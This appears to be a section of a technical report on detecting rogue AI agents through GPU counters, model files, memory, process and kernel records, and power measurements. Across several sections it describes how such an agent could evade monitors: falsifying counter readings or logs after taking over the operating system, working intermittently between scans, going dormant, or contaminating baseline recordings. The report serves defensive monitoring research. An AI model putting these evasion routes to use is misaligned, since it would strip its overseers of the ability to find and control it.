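Hardware counters have worked much less well for detecting malware in general. In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) ran 962 malicious and 962 innocent programs on physical Windows machines and tried six kinds of classifier. They mainly criticized earlier researchers for often putting recordings of the same program in both the training and test data, because a detector in real use has to classify programs it was not trained on.

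Zhou and colleagues' classifiers did worse when the test programs were kept out of the training data. The F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 84.8% to 81.3% for the best classifier, a random forest, and from 78.8% to 35.7% for a neural network. With equal numbers of malicious and innocent samples, the random forest's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the innocent ones, which is too many for it to be useful as an alarm on its own.

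They also built ransomware into Notepad++, a text editor, so that it encrypted a picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers missed it entirely because the editor's normal activity hid the small changes in the counters.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this failure is fundamental because "malicious" describes a program's purpose, not the computation it performs. Ransomware encrypts files, as does a person protecting private documents, and the processor performs the same operations in both cases. The difference is who holds the key, which no hardware counter records.

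This objection applies fully to a detector meant to recognise rogue inference, because the same model doing the same work would produce the same counts whether or not its owner had started it. The objection is much weaker against cryptomining detection, because mining is itself a kind of computation. It is also weaker against a detector that only looks for inference.

The criticism of test data also applies partly to the cryptomining study. Gangwal and colleagues withheld some mining programs from training, but they used the same 11 ordinary tasks for training and testing. Their results therefore provide little evidence about false alarms from unfamiliar software. None of the ordinary tasks involved running a large language model, which many innocent users now do on their own machines.

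The counts can also be unreliable. In *SoK*, a 2019 review of how researchers use hardware counters, Das, Werner and colleagues found that only 4 of 41 security papers acknowledged that identical runs of a program can give different counts. One cause is interruptions by the operating system. Another is that programs take turns on a processor core, and the counters add up events from all of them. Monitoring software has to save the counts at every switch to keep each program's counts separate, and much of it did not.

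Das and colleagues tested the effect on malware detection. One malicious program was switched in or out 11,735 times in a minute, so about 15% of its records could have been incomplete or mixed with another program's events. Saving the counts properly raised the average F1 score from 87% to 89%, but they still concluded that counters were "too fragile" to be the only source of data for this kind of detection.

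Later work gives little reason to dismiss these criticisms. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in a follow-up, *A Cautionary Tale*, that many researchers had since avoided the shortcomings identified earlier. This improves the methods but does not show that detection works. In *SoK*, Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024) reviewed the use of counters to detect attacks that steal information through a processor's shared memory, and found that most of the promising results were unlikely to carry over to realistic use.

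A processor's performance counters can record only a few kinds of event at a time, so a malware detector that needs many kinds has to run a program repeatedly. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy a detector loses with fewer counters. On a balanced set of 7,400 samples, a neural network was right 82.3% of the time with 16 counters and 76.6% with two. Combining several networks raised accuracy with four counters from 79.0% to 80.1%. Using fewer counters may make detection faster, but an error rate of about one in five is still far too high for an alarm.

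Noise in the counts matters less for detecting a large model than for detecting most malware. Das and colleagues warn that variation of 1% to 5% can spoil a detector that depends on small differences between programs. A GPU going from idle to almost constant use is a far bigger change, and an administrator could see it without a classifier. The administrator would then have to find out whose job it was.

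### Telling GPU jobs apart

Researchers have recently begun using a GPU's ordinary monitoring data to classify what it is doing. They usually aim to help regulators verify limits on AI training, so they have focused mainly on distinguishing training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the largest set of tests described here.

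Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as having it read text during inference. Both use a forward pass, in which the model processes text through its weights. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop GPU to data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 36 cryptomining runs. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else. The researchers took nine NVML readings every second and calculated 166 statistics for each 30-second window, such as average power, the variation in utilisation and any repeating pattern.

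A random forest then classified each window as training or not. It was right for 98.2% of windows, detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against disguises that exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the detector and were missing from the detector's own training data.

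A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 88 false alarms a day on a GPU used only for inference, if the errors were evenly spread. In practice, a few unusual jobs would probably cause most of them. An administrator could also raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

The bigger difficulty in finding a silent agent is that this detector looks for training, while the example agent performs inference. The detector would correctly classify the agent's activity as "not training", as it would an authorised chatbot or a film studio's rendering job. The researchers' system has a preliminary stage that separates AI work from other computing, which could be useful on a machine where nobody should be running a model, but the error rates above do not describe that stage.

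The detector might be more useful for finding other work on GPUs reserved for training, such as an agent running copies of a model. In the researchers' data, an alarm for any work that does not look like training would catch about 97% of non-training windows and misclassify 1.1% of training windows, or about 32 a day on each GPU. Ordinary training might cause fewer of these errors, since many of the training runs in the data were disguised. This use would still depend on the agent's inference resembling the inference in the experiment.

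Unlike the laptop signatures for cryptomining, this method carried over to other hardware reasonably well. When trained on eight GPU models, the detector was at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary jobs on the ninth. When trained on a single consumer GPU, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. An organisation would probably need examples from a range of hardware to rely on such a detector.

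Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. Of 286 configurations of non-training work on one GPU, 101 (35.3%) fell within the range for training. Reading prompts with a language model could match training almost exactly, while writing tokens remained memory-bound. A detector that used only intensity would therefore mistake part of an agent's normal cycle for training, so they also used changes over time.

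More detailed counters can distinguish between kinds of inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, identified families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its profiling tool added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That is acceptable for occasional inspection but not for continuous monitoring. WAVE also identifies which kind of model is running rather than who started it, which is what a security team mainly needs to know.

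### Shared machines, bursts and dormancy

Where people already use local models, a rogue agent may not produce unusual counter readings. A research group's GPU might run authorised inference all day, and a rogue agent could add more load of the same kind. The total load might be higher than expected, but a colleague's large job could also cause that.

In an early test, Benda and colleagues recorded 99% utilisation on a GPU they believed was idle, because the cluster's scheduling system had placed other users' jobs on it. They solved the problem by reserving a whole GPU for each test, which a busy computing centre cannot always do. A tripwire for unexpected GPU use would have raised a false alarm, and only the scheduler's records could have shown the cause.

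High utilisation is more informative on a machine that should be idle. If a company's records show no scheduled work on a GPU over a weekend, several hours of heavy use are worth investigating. The false alarm rate of this check would depend on how complete those records are, and the studies of counters did not measure it.

An agent's activity is also less steady than a miner's. Suppose the example agent reads a 4,000-token prompt, writes a 300-token command and waits 20 seconds for a tool to finish. Reading takes about 0.7 seconds and writing takes 8, so the GPU is busy for about 30% of the cycle. A monitor that samples once a second might catch the arithmetic-heavy prompt processing only once, or miss it. If the agent works on several tasks in parallel, some may use the GPU while others wait, and the load could look almost continuous.

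*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* measures how steadily a job keeps a GPU active, and a similar measure might separate an agent from a miner. It would be less likely to separate an agent from a person using a local chatbot, who also alternates between requests and pauses. Rahman and Tajdari name language, image and speech models as their inference workloads, but not agents that stop to use tools. They acknowledge that they did not test systems serving many users at once, which is how a lot of authorised inference runs.

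All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the counters or substitute false data on the way to the monitor, and they call for hardware protections to prevent this. On an ordinary machine, the monitoring software depends on the operating system, so if an agent has gained full control of that system, the machine's owner can't be sure that a normal reading means normal activity.

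A hybrid agent leaves very little for these counters to measure on the machine where it acts. When an agent of either kind is dormant, the counters look like those of any idle machine, and even a perfect detector of inference would not find the agent until it resumed work.

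## Memory, model files and process records

A dormant local agent does no computing, but it still has to keep its weights somewhere. The machine's owner can look for the model on disk or in memory, or check the operating system's records of which programs ran and what they opened.

### The size of the weights

The size of a model's weights depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely the file stores each one:

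weight size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Nine billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 4.5 gigabytes. The example agent's 27 billion at 16 bits take up 54 gigabytes, and 122 billion at 8 bits take up 122 gigabytes. Actual files are slightly larger because they also contain a description of the model and, at low precision, scaling factors that convert the stored numbers back to approximate weights.

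Quantisation means storing parameters in fewer bits. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that one common method reduces weights to three or four bits each with minimal loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the example agent's model would take up 13.5 gigabytes, so an administrator looking for a particular model by size has to allow for several versions of it.

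Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but all the weights normally stay in memory. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token, and its weights take up 93.4 gigabytes at 16 bits. Such a model leaves a large memory trace for the amount of computing it does.

### The key-value cache

A running model also needs working memory that grows with the text. For every token it processes, standard attention produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model needs again for each later token. The software saves them in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recalculate them. Patel and Singh's formula, written out in words, is:

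cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 at the start is for the key and the value. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Qwen, Alibaba's model-development group, publishes the configuration of Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size as the example agent's model. Of its 64 layers, 16 use standard attention, and the other 48 use a different kind whose memory does not grow with the text. Each standard layer has 4 key-value heads with a dimension of 256, so at 2 bytes per number the cache grows by 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 6.6 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes if all 64 layers used standard attention.

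The example agent has 26 gigabytes of GPU memory left after loading its weights. With this model, that holds just under 400,000 tokens across all the texts the agent is working on, or slightly fewer because intermediate results also take up some of the memory.

In other models the cache can be larger than the weights. Patel and Singh calculate that a text of about 128,000 tokens would need a 68.7-gigabyte cache in LLaMA-2 7B, whose weights take up 13.4 gigabytes. LLaMA-3 8B, a newer model with fewer key-value heads, would need 17.2 gigabytes for the cache and 16 for the weights.

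*HeadInfer* (2025) describes a method that moves most of the cache from the GPU to main memory. In one test the full cache took up about 500 gigabytes, of which only 3.9 were on the GPU at any time. A GPU's memory reading can therefore greatly understate how much memory an agent is using, although the rest should appear in the figures for main memory.

Memory use is often a steadier trace than processor activity. While the example agent waits 20 seconds for a tool to finish, its GPU may be idle, but the 54 gigabytes of weights normally stay in the GPU's memory, so a monitor that checked once a minute would find them each time. Some software, however, unloads a model after a few idle minutes. Nvidia's standard tools list which process is using the memory, but the reading does not always show the model's size, because some software reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts.

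### Model files on disk

Much of the software that runs models on personal computers uses the GGUF file format. According to its specification, *gguf.md*, a single file should contain everything needed to load the model. The file begins with the letters "GGUF", followed by a version number and a count of the blocks of weights.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) recommends searching the whole disk image for this header, because that can find a model in an unexpected folder. The description after the header gives the model's architecture, number of parameters, quantisation level and vocabulary, which can be enough to identify it.

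Four letters can also appear by chance. Searching every position in a terabyte of random data would produce about 230 accidental matches. Searching only the first four bytes of each of a million random files would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing one. An investigator can rule out most false matches by checking whether a sensible version number and description follow the letters.

Ollama, a popular program for running local models, names each block of model data after its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. It also keeps a file, the manifest, that lists each model's hashes. An investigator can compare these with the hashes of published models. A match identifies the model but doesn't show who downloaded it or whether they had permission, and retrained weights will not match the published hashes.

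### Models in memory

A program can load a model by mapping the model file into memory. The operating system then gives the file's contents addresses in the program's memory and reads each part from disk when the program first needs it. The system keeps a list of the files each program has mapped, so an administrator could see that an unfamiliar background process has mapped a 54-gigabyte model file. The list also includes software libraries, and library names such as "ggml" and "llama" suggest that the program runs language models.

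Overall memory figures may show plenty of memory available on a machine running a large model, because many tools count the contents of mapped files as disk cache, which the system can discard. If the model file is too big for main memory, the machine has to reread parts of it from disk for every token, and this constant disk activity is another trace.

On Linux, deleting a mapped file removes its name, but its contents still take up disk space until the program exits. Linux marks the file as deleted in the list of mapped files, much as it did with BPFDoor's program file. The disk would also have 54 gigabytes in use that no visible file accounted for.

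If the model runs on a GPU, the program may close the file after copying the weights there. GPU memory has its own address space, which ordinary memory forensics does not cover. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover models from copies of both main memory and GPU memory. GPU memory holds the weights as long runs of numbers with no visible boundaries, so the software first finds the program's description of the model in main memory and uses it to work out where each block of weights begins and ends.

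They recovered all 30 models they tested and restarted each one on another machine. The largest had about 94 million parameters, while the example agent's model has nearly 300 times as many. Recovery and restarting took up to six hours, and the method assumes the program uses a common framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The method therefore suits investigating a suspicious process rather than routine checks. It could be useful if an agent had altered its own weights and investigators needed to test the altered version.

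### Process and kernel records

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to start a program or open a file. Monitoring software can record these requests along with the time, the user account and the program responsible. On Windows, Microsoft's Sysmon tool records new processes, network connections and, if an administrator switches this on, the internet addresses each process looks up. Linux has a similar audit system. When a program maps a model file into memory, the record may show that it opened the file once but not that it then read 54 gigabytes.

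The operating system also records which process started which. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a working agent as often being a tree of processes, in which the agent's own program has started shells (programs that run typed commands), browsers and tool servers. The processes above the agent's program may show whether a person's login session, a timer or another program started it.

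Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their experiment, and their detector correctly attributed one of the test programs to the agent that had started it. To keep the coding agent out of the results, they began launching each test program through an intermediate process that exited immediately. The list of running processes then no longer showed the coding agent as an ancestor of the test programs. A kernel record made when each process started would have preserved that link.

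### What survives a reboot or a deletion

| Trace | After a reboot | After someone deletes the model file |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Remains | Contents may remain on disk until new data replaces them |
| Files that list downloaded models | Remain | Depends on the software |
| Saved conversations and request logs | Remain | Remain unless someone deletes them too |
| Command history | Usually remains, up to a size limit | Remains |
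| Windows records of programs that ran | Remain for a limited time | Remain |
| Kernel event records | Remain if monitoring software saved them | Remain |
| Process list, ancestry and mapped files | Lost | Remain until the program exits |
| Main and GPU memory | Lost, except for any parts of main memory the system had copied to disk | Remain until the program exits |

A hard disk may keep a deleted file's contents until new data overwrites them, but many solid-state drives erase them soon after deletion. When a user deletes a model's weights, LM Studio, another program for running local models, can leave behind folders labelled with the model's name.

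Murtuza tested how much of a conversation with a local model remains after a normal shutdown. He ran ten prompts in each of three programs on both Windows and Linux, then searched the disks. LM Studio had saved every prompt and reply. Ollama had saved every prompt typed at its command line, but no replies. With llama.cpp, a more basic program that the other two build on, he recovered prompts included in the command that started it, but none typed in later. He says that copying the machine's memory during the session may be the only way to get those later prompts.

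An agent would usually send its prompts through a programming interface rather than type them at a command line. Ollama's prompt history omits these requests. Its server log can record the requests, but includes their text only if detailed logging is on. LM Studio keeps a separate store of requests from other programs, which can grow to more than 500 megabytes under heavy use. The choice of software could therefore determine whether an investigator finds an agent's full reasoning or only evidence that a model was running.

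The agent's long-term memory is another possible source of traces. Many programs that work with local models store records in SQLite, a common database format, and investigators can sometimes recover deleted entries from unused parts of the database file. Murtuza examined software versions from August 2025 and assumed that the user had not used sophisticated methods to hide evidence, so his recovery rates are best-case figures.

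### A test on company computers

Canale and Soulis tested how well some of these traces, used together, detect "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. Most such agents do what their users ask, but a rogue agent on the same computer could leave similar traces.

The paper sorts agents and related software into nine classes and describes six layers of evidence. Two layers, the structure of running processes and network connections, show current activity. The other four are the program's identity, installation records, configuration and history, which can remain when nothing is running. The table lists the main evidence from these four layers for each class.

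| Class | Example | Main evidence when not running |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Identity, installation, configuration, history |
| AI extensions for other code editors | GitHub Copilot | Installation, configuration |
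| Software for running local models | Ollama | Identity, installation, configuration, history |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Programming frameworks for agents | CrewAI | Installation |
| Home-made agents | A short script | None; sometimes configuration |
| Supporting software | A tool server | Configuration |

On one workstation, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A home-made Python agent left only a shell and a connection to a model provider. Windows also recorded that Python had run, but many harmless programs use Python. A rogue agent that wrote its own control software would probably look more like the home-made agent, although one that ran its model locally would also have the weights on disk.

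Canale and Soulis argue that the structure of processes and connections is not enough to identify an agent. A script that repeatedly contacts a model provider and runs commands has the same structure as one that contacts a software package index instead, so a detector that ignored the destination would have to flag both or neither. They call the second script a "behavioural twin". They accept that finer details, such as the timing of a model's replies, might separate the two, but they did not test this.

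Their open-source program, Agent Detector, avoids the problem by checking which service a process contacts. It scans a Windows computer once an hour and compares what it finds with 39 known tools and 184 entries for AI services. To find agents not on the list of tools, it looks mainly for a process that communicates with a model and has started a shell. It can also flag a process that has loaded an inference library or uses a network port typical of local model software. The program does not read prompts or block anything. It shows the user a notice about company policy and records that they accepted it.

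The test bench had 12 synthetic agents and 9 innocent workloads. Three workloads were behavioural twins, five were ordinary programming tasks such as downloading and building software, and one repeated a situation that caused a false alarm in an earlier version. Each test program ran for 8 seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis repeated the bench five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

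The table compares Agent Detector with three simpler rules. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of agents found. The results are for ordinary user rights. A program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Innocent workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
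| Script interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any program with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rules flagged all three behavioural twins and an ordinary software installation. On the researchers' workstation, the third rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program.

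With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents, again with no false alarms. The agent it missed worked intermittently and escaped detection because of the timing of the scans rather than the level of access.

A scan took a median of 154 milliseconds and used 406 milliseconds of processor time across several cores. Hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day. More frequent scans would still use little processor time, at least on a machine like this one.

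### Why the perfect score is misleading

With so few test programs, the 95% confidence intervals for Agent Detector's precision and recall both run from 74% to 100%. The detector raised no false alarms in nine workloads, but the same method gives an upper limit of about 34% for the false-alarm rate. Counting an agent as detected when the detector finds it in most of its runs also hides some misses. The detector missed two agents in two of their five runs each, so it found agents in 56 of 60 individual tests, or 93%.

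Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector after seeing how earlier versions performed in bench tests. One version flagged a harmless workload, and the next missed all four agents that used providers behind shared delivery networks. The final version handled these cases, but because it was corrected in response to them, they don't show how it would perform on unfamiliar programs.

The largest problem is that the researchers' synthetic agents were "easy to see". All but one of those that used a remote service kept a connection open almost constantly, and most kept a shell open too. Real agents pause, close connections and start a new shell for each command. The 100% recall is therefore closer to a best case for agents scanned while working than to an estimate of what an hourly scan would find. The twins, however, were a worst case for the simpler rules.

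None of the agents ran a real model. Eleven imitated hybrid agents and contacted remote services, most of them with an invalid access key. The single "local" agent used a small web server on Ollama's usual port, with no model weights. The results therefore provide no evidence on whether 54 gigabytes of weights can be found in memory.

### The effect of delay

Many AI providers use content-delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses, so an address alone doesn't show which service a program is contacting. To identify the service, Agent Detector checks the computer's DNS cache, a temporary list of recently looked-up names and their addresses. If an entry expires while the connection is still open, the detector can no longer identify the connection.

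To measure this, the researchers kept agents connected to four such providers for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. They ran each agent three times. The detector identified the connection in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. OpenAI's entries lasted at most a minute, and the detector never identified the connection in one of the three OpenAI runs.

An hourly scan would do much worse. If an agent starts at a random time and keeps a single connection open, the next scan has at most about an 8% chance of falling within the connection's first five minutes. Later scans would also miss it unless some program looked up the provider's name again. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses used only for its service, so a scan can identify a connection to that range for as long as the connection lasts.

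Scans can also miss an agent that works intermittently. The researchers ran an agent that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed each connection after five. In 40 scans at random times, Agent Detector found it 15 times, or 38%. Only 4 scans caught a connection and a shell together, and the detector would need both if the provider were behind a shared network.

If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, an agent that kept up this pattern for eight hours would escape all eight scans only about 2% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because the scans and the agent's requests both followed regular schedules on the bench. In that test, a difference of about a second in the timing of the third scan determined whether the detector found the agent.

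Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted service. Continuous kernel records could catch the short-lived agent, but Canale and Soulis did not test them. Such records would not solve the problem of unlisted services, because someone would still have to identify where each connection leads.

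Most of these failures concern the network, so they matter more for hybrid agents than for local ones, whose model files do not expire after five minutes. Agent Detector checks the usual folders for some local models but does not search for large model files elsewhere. A slower search of the whole disk could find them.

### Computers that already have models

Finding a model file on a computer is becoming weaker evidence that something is wrong. Apple, Microsoft and Google have added small language models to some of their operating systems and browsers, and other programs include their own. LM Studio, for example, comes with a small model for searching documents. An administrator who treated every model file as suspicious would have to investigate many ordinary computers.

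Agent software is common too, especially among programmers. Canale and Soulis cite a study by the security company Snyk of nearly 10,000 developer environments, 50.8% of which had at least one tool server of the kind agents use. An alert for such servers would have gone off in about half of those environments. A list of approved models and tools for each machine would reduce false alarms, but it would not reveal a rogue agent that used an approved model.

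Small models are also hard to notice by size. A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 4.5 gigabytes plus its cache, and a web browser or game can use as much. The example agent's 54 gigabytes would stand out on most office computers but not on a server that stores videos or research data.

None of the studies described here measured how many machines would set off a false alarm for unexplained model files. The rate would depend heavily on the kind of machine, and might be close to zero on a company's payroll server.

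### Records on a machine the agent controls

An agent with sufficient access can change or delete many of the records that might reveal it. Murtuza notes that a user can delete Ollama's server log or send it to another location. Agent Detector makes a record when a user accepts its notice, but any program running under that user's account could fake one. Canale and Soulis therefore recommend accepting scan results only if they come from the operating system's own account, though this would not help if the agent had taken over that account.

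Copying records to another machine as soon as the system makes them protects the records already sent. It also makes it possible to notice when records stop arriving. Agent Detector sends a summary after every scan, and Canale and Soulis suggest treating more than a day without one as a warning sign, though a switched-off laptop would also send nothing.

Murtuza suggests linking log entries with hashes so that an altered entry no longer matches those after it. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the method works only if someone keeps a recent hash elsewhere. The method also cannot show that the original entries were true.

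Investigators can avoid relying on the suspect operating system by copying the disk and examining it on another machine. A full set of weights will take up space on the disk even if its name and location are misleading. But switching the machine off erases its memory, so investigators usually need to copy the memory first, and the tools for doing so generally run on the suspect system. With a virtual machine, the host can copy the memory from outside.

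## Electricity use and heat

An agent that controls a computer can change the computer's records, but running a model there still uses electricity. A meter outside the machine can measure that electricity without relying on the machine's software. How much one can learn from the reading depends on what else the meter covers, because one GPU is a large load in a home but a negligible one in a data centre.

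### Why computing uses power

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's power:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency + static power

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch in a given clock cycle, and capacitance is how much charge they hold per volt. Static power is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. Nearly all the energy the chip uses becomes heat, so a GPU drawing 400 watts warms a room as much as a 400-watt heater.

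Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 GPU drawing between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, with the highest reading just after a heavy job. An agent that brought the same GPU to its 400-watt limit would raise its power draw to about four to six times the idle level.

### Where to measure it

The closest sensor is on the GPU, but whoever controls the machine's software could falsify its readings, as with the other chip counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem with a probe clamped around the supply cable. Someone has to install the probe, however, and protect it from tampering.

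Meters further from the chip cover more equipment, so the agent accounts for a smaller share of each reading. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a current rack-sized system, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The table uses that figure only for scale, because the example agent runs on an A100, an older chip.

| Place | What the reading covers | Effect of an agent drawing 400 watts |
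|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the GPU | One GPU | Four to six times the idle draw |
| Server's power cable | GPUs, main processor, memory and fans | Clear on an idle machine; less than an eighth of the total on a busy eight-GPU server |
| Rack | Dozens of GPUs | About 0.2% of a current high-density rack |
| Home electricity meter | Everything in the home | About a third of an average American home's use |
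| Data centre's grid connection | The whole site | 0.0004% of 100 megawatts |
| Thermal camera | Surface temperatures | As much heat as about four people at rest |

### The example agent's daily use

The example agent's GPU would use 9.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day if it drew 400 watts around the clock. An average American home uses about 29 kWh a day and many European homes use around 10, so a householder could notice the increase on a bill. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 2.4 million kWh a day.

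The GPU uses at most 9.6 kWh a day, since that figure assumes full power all day. If the GPU would otherwise have been on but idle, the agent adds only 7.3 to 8.1 kWh. The rest of the machine and the building's cooling add to the total. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites a Google figure for total energy use of about 1.7 times that of the active AI chips, once the other equipment, spare capacity and infrastructure are included. At that ratio, the data centre would use about 16 kWh a day to run the agent.

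Spread over 5 million tokens, 9.6 kWh is 6.9 joules per token. Published measurements vary widely around this figure, depending mainly on how many texts the GPU processes at once. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a 32-billion-parameter model working on large batches of text in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. Yang and Armour's measurements include larger models handling one request at a time. *Position* (2026), a paper on energy as a measure of inference, collects earlier measurements, including one that falls between these. The last column shows what 5 million tokens would use at each rate.

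| Source | Model | Hardware | Texts at once | Joules per token | kWh for 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, conversation | 32 billion parameters | One B200 | 512 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Chung and colleagues, reasoning problems | 32 billion parameters | One B200 | 128 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| *Position* | About 65 billion parameters | H100 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Yang and Armour | 12 billion parameters used per token | Eight H100s | 1 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
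| Yang and Armour | 70 billion parameters | Eight H100s | 1 | 33 | 46 |

None of these tests used an A100, so they check only the order of magnitude. They also show how much energy large batches save. When Yang and Armour switched from large batches to one request at a time, output fell by a factor of 11, but power fell by a factor of only 1.5.

More reasoning also uses more electricity. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the same model used 95 joules for an average conversational reply and 2,192 joules for an answer to a reasoning problem. Most of the difference came from length, since the reasoning answers had 11 times as many tokens.

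An agent that often waits for its tools would use less electricity. In the cycle described earlier, with the GPU busy 30% of the time, average power would be roughly 165 to 190 watts, or 4 to 4.5 kWh a day. A dormant agent adds nothing, and a hybrid agent adds very little where it acts.

### Detecting malware from power draw

Researchers looked for malware in power measurements well before anyone worried about AI agents. Clark, Ransford and Fu (2012) observed that as manufacturers reduced the power computers use when idle, activity became easier to pick out at the electrical outlet. A year later, *WattsUpDoc*, by Clark, Ransford and colleagues, tested the idea on two machines whose owners often can't install antivirus software: a pharmaceutical compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and a computer that controls equipment in an electrical substation.

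The researchers placed a small resistor in the outlet's circuit and measured the voltage across it 250,000 times a second. They split the recordings into five-second samples and calculated features such as average power and the strength of different frequencies. They trained classifiers on samples of normal work and samples from machines infected with common malware from 2011 and 2012 or with imitations the researchers wrote.

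The best classifiers were right about 94% of the time on the compounder and 99.5% on the substation computer when tested on malware in the training data. When the researchers trained on half of the real malware programs and tested on the others, accuracy fell to 88.5% and 84.9%. On the substation computer, the system missed about 19% of samples from unfamiliar malware.

The false-alarm rates were worse than the accuracy suggests, because most test samples came from infected machines. The published precision and recall for unfamiliar malware imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of normal samples on the compounder and 4% on the substation computer. With a sample every five seconds, even 4% would mean more than 600 false alarms a day. Clark and colleagues intended the system mainly to gather evidence for later investigation, and excluded attackers who design malware to defeat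 power analysis.

Both machines suited the method because each repeated a few tasks. The compounder ran one full-screen program, and the largest change in its power use came from its pump, which raised the total by more than 30%. An ordinary PC runs many programs at once and its owner keeps adding new ones, so it has no stable pattern of power use to compare against. Clark and colleagues expected their system to raise false alarms on such a machine.

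Much of the later work concerns small connected devices, which are also fairly predictable. *Advancing Machine Learning Strategies for Power Consumption-Based IoT Botnet Detection* cites an earlier neural network that distinguished compromised devices from normal ones with over 96% accuracy. A device's power use may drift with age or temperature, which a short test would not show, so *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection for IoT Microcontrollers Using Power Side-Channel Fingerprinting* follows a set of small microcontrollers for 45 days.

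### Power probes on AI chips

Two experiments in 2026 applied the method to an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded its supply current 10 million times a second while it trained or ran 17 language models and performed 25 other tasks. Their classifier needed five seconds of current to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Most of the useful information was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, so a much slower and cheaper probe might do nearly as well.

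Unlike the training detectors that rely on chip counters, this classifier treats inference as a separate category, so it could reveal that a GPU meant for rendering or scientific simulation was running a language model. It could not identify who started the model, and the researchers tested only one GPU.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity (a small language model reading prompts and writing text, and the GPU sitting idle). The detector sampled the supply current about 200,000 times a second and flagged anything that looked different from those recordings. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds.

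It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is nearly three a day for each GPU, but because this estimate is based on a single alarm, the true rate could be anywhere from well under one a day to about 15. An organisation with a thousand GPUs might have to investigate thousands of alarms a day.

Kimpson also showed that the monitor's accuracy depends on what is in the baseline recordings. When the recordings left out the idle state, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Installing a new program on a general-purpose computer would cause the same problem. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of normal work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any extra false alarms. The owner therefore has to make the recordings while the machine is known to be clean, because a rogue agent included in the baseline would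 look normal.

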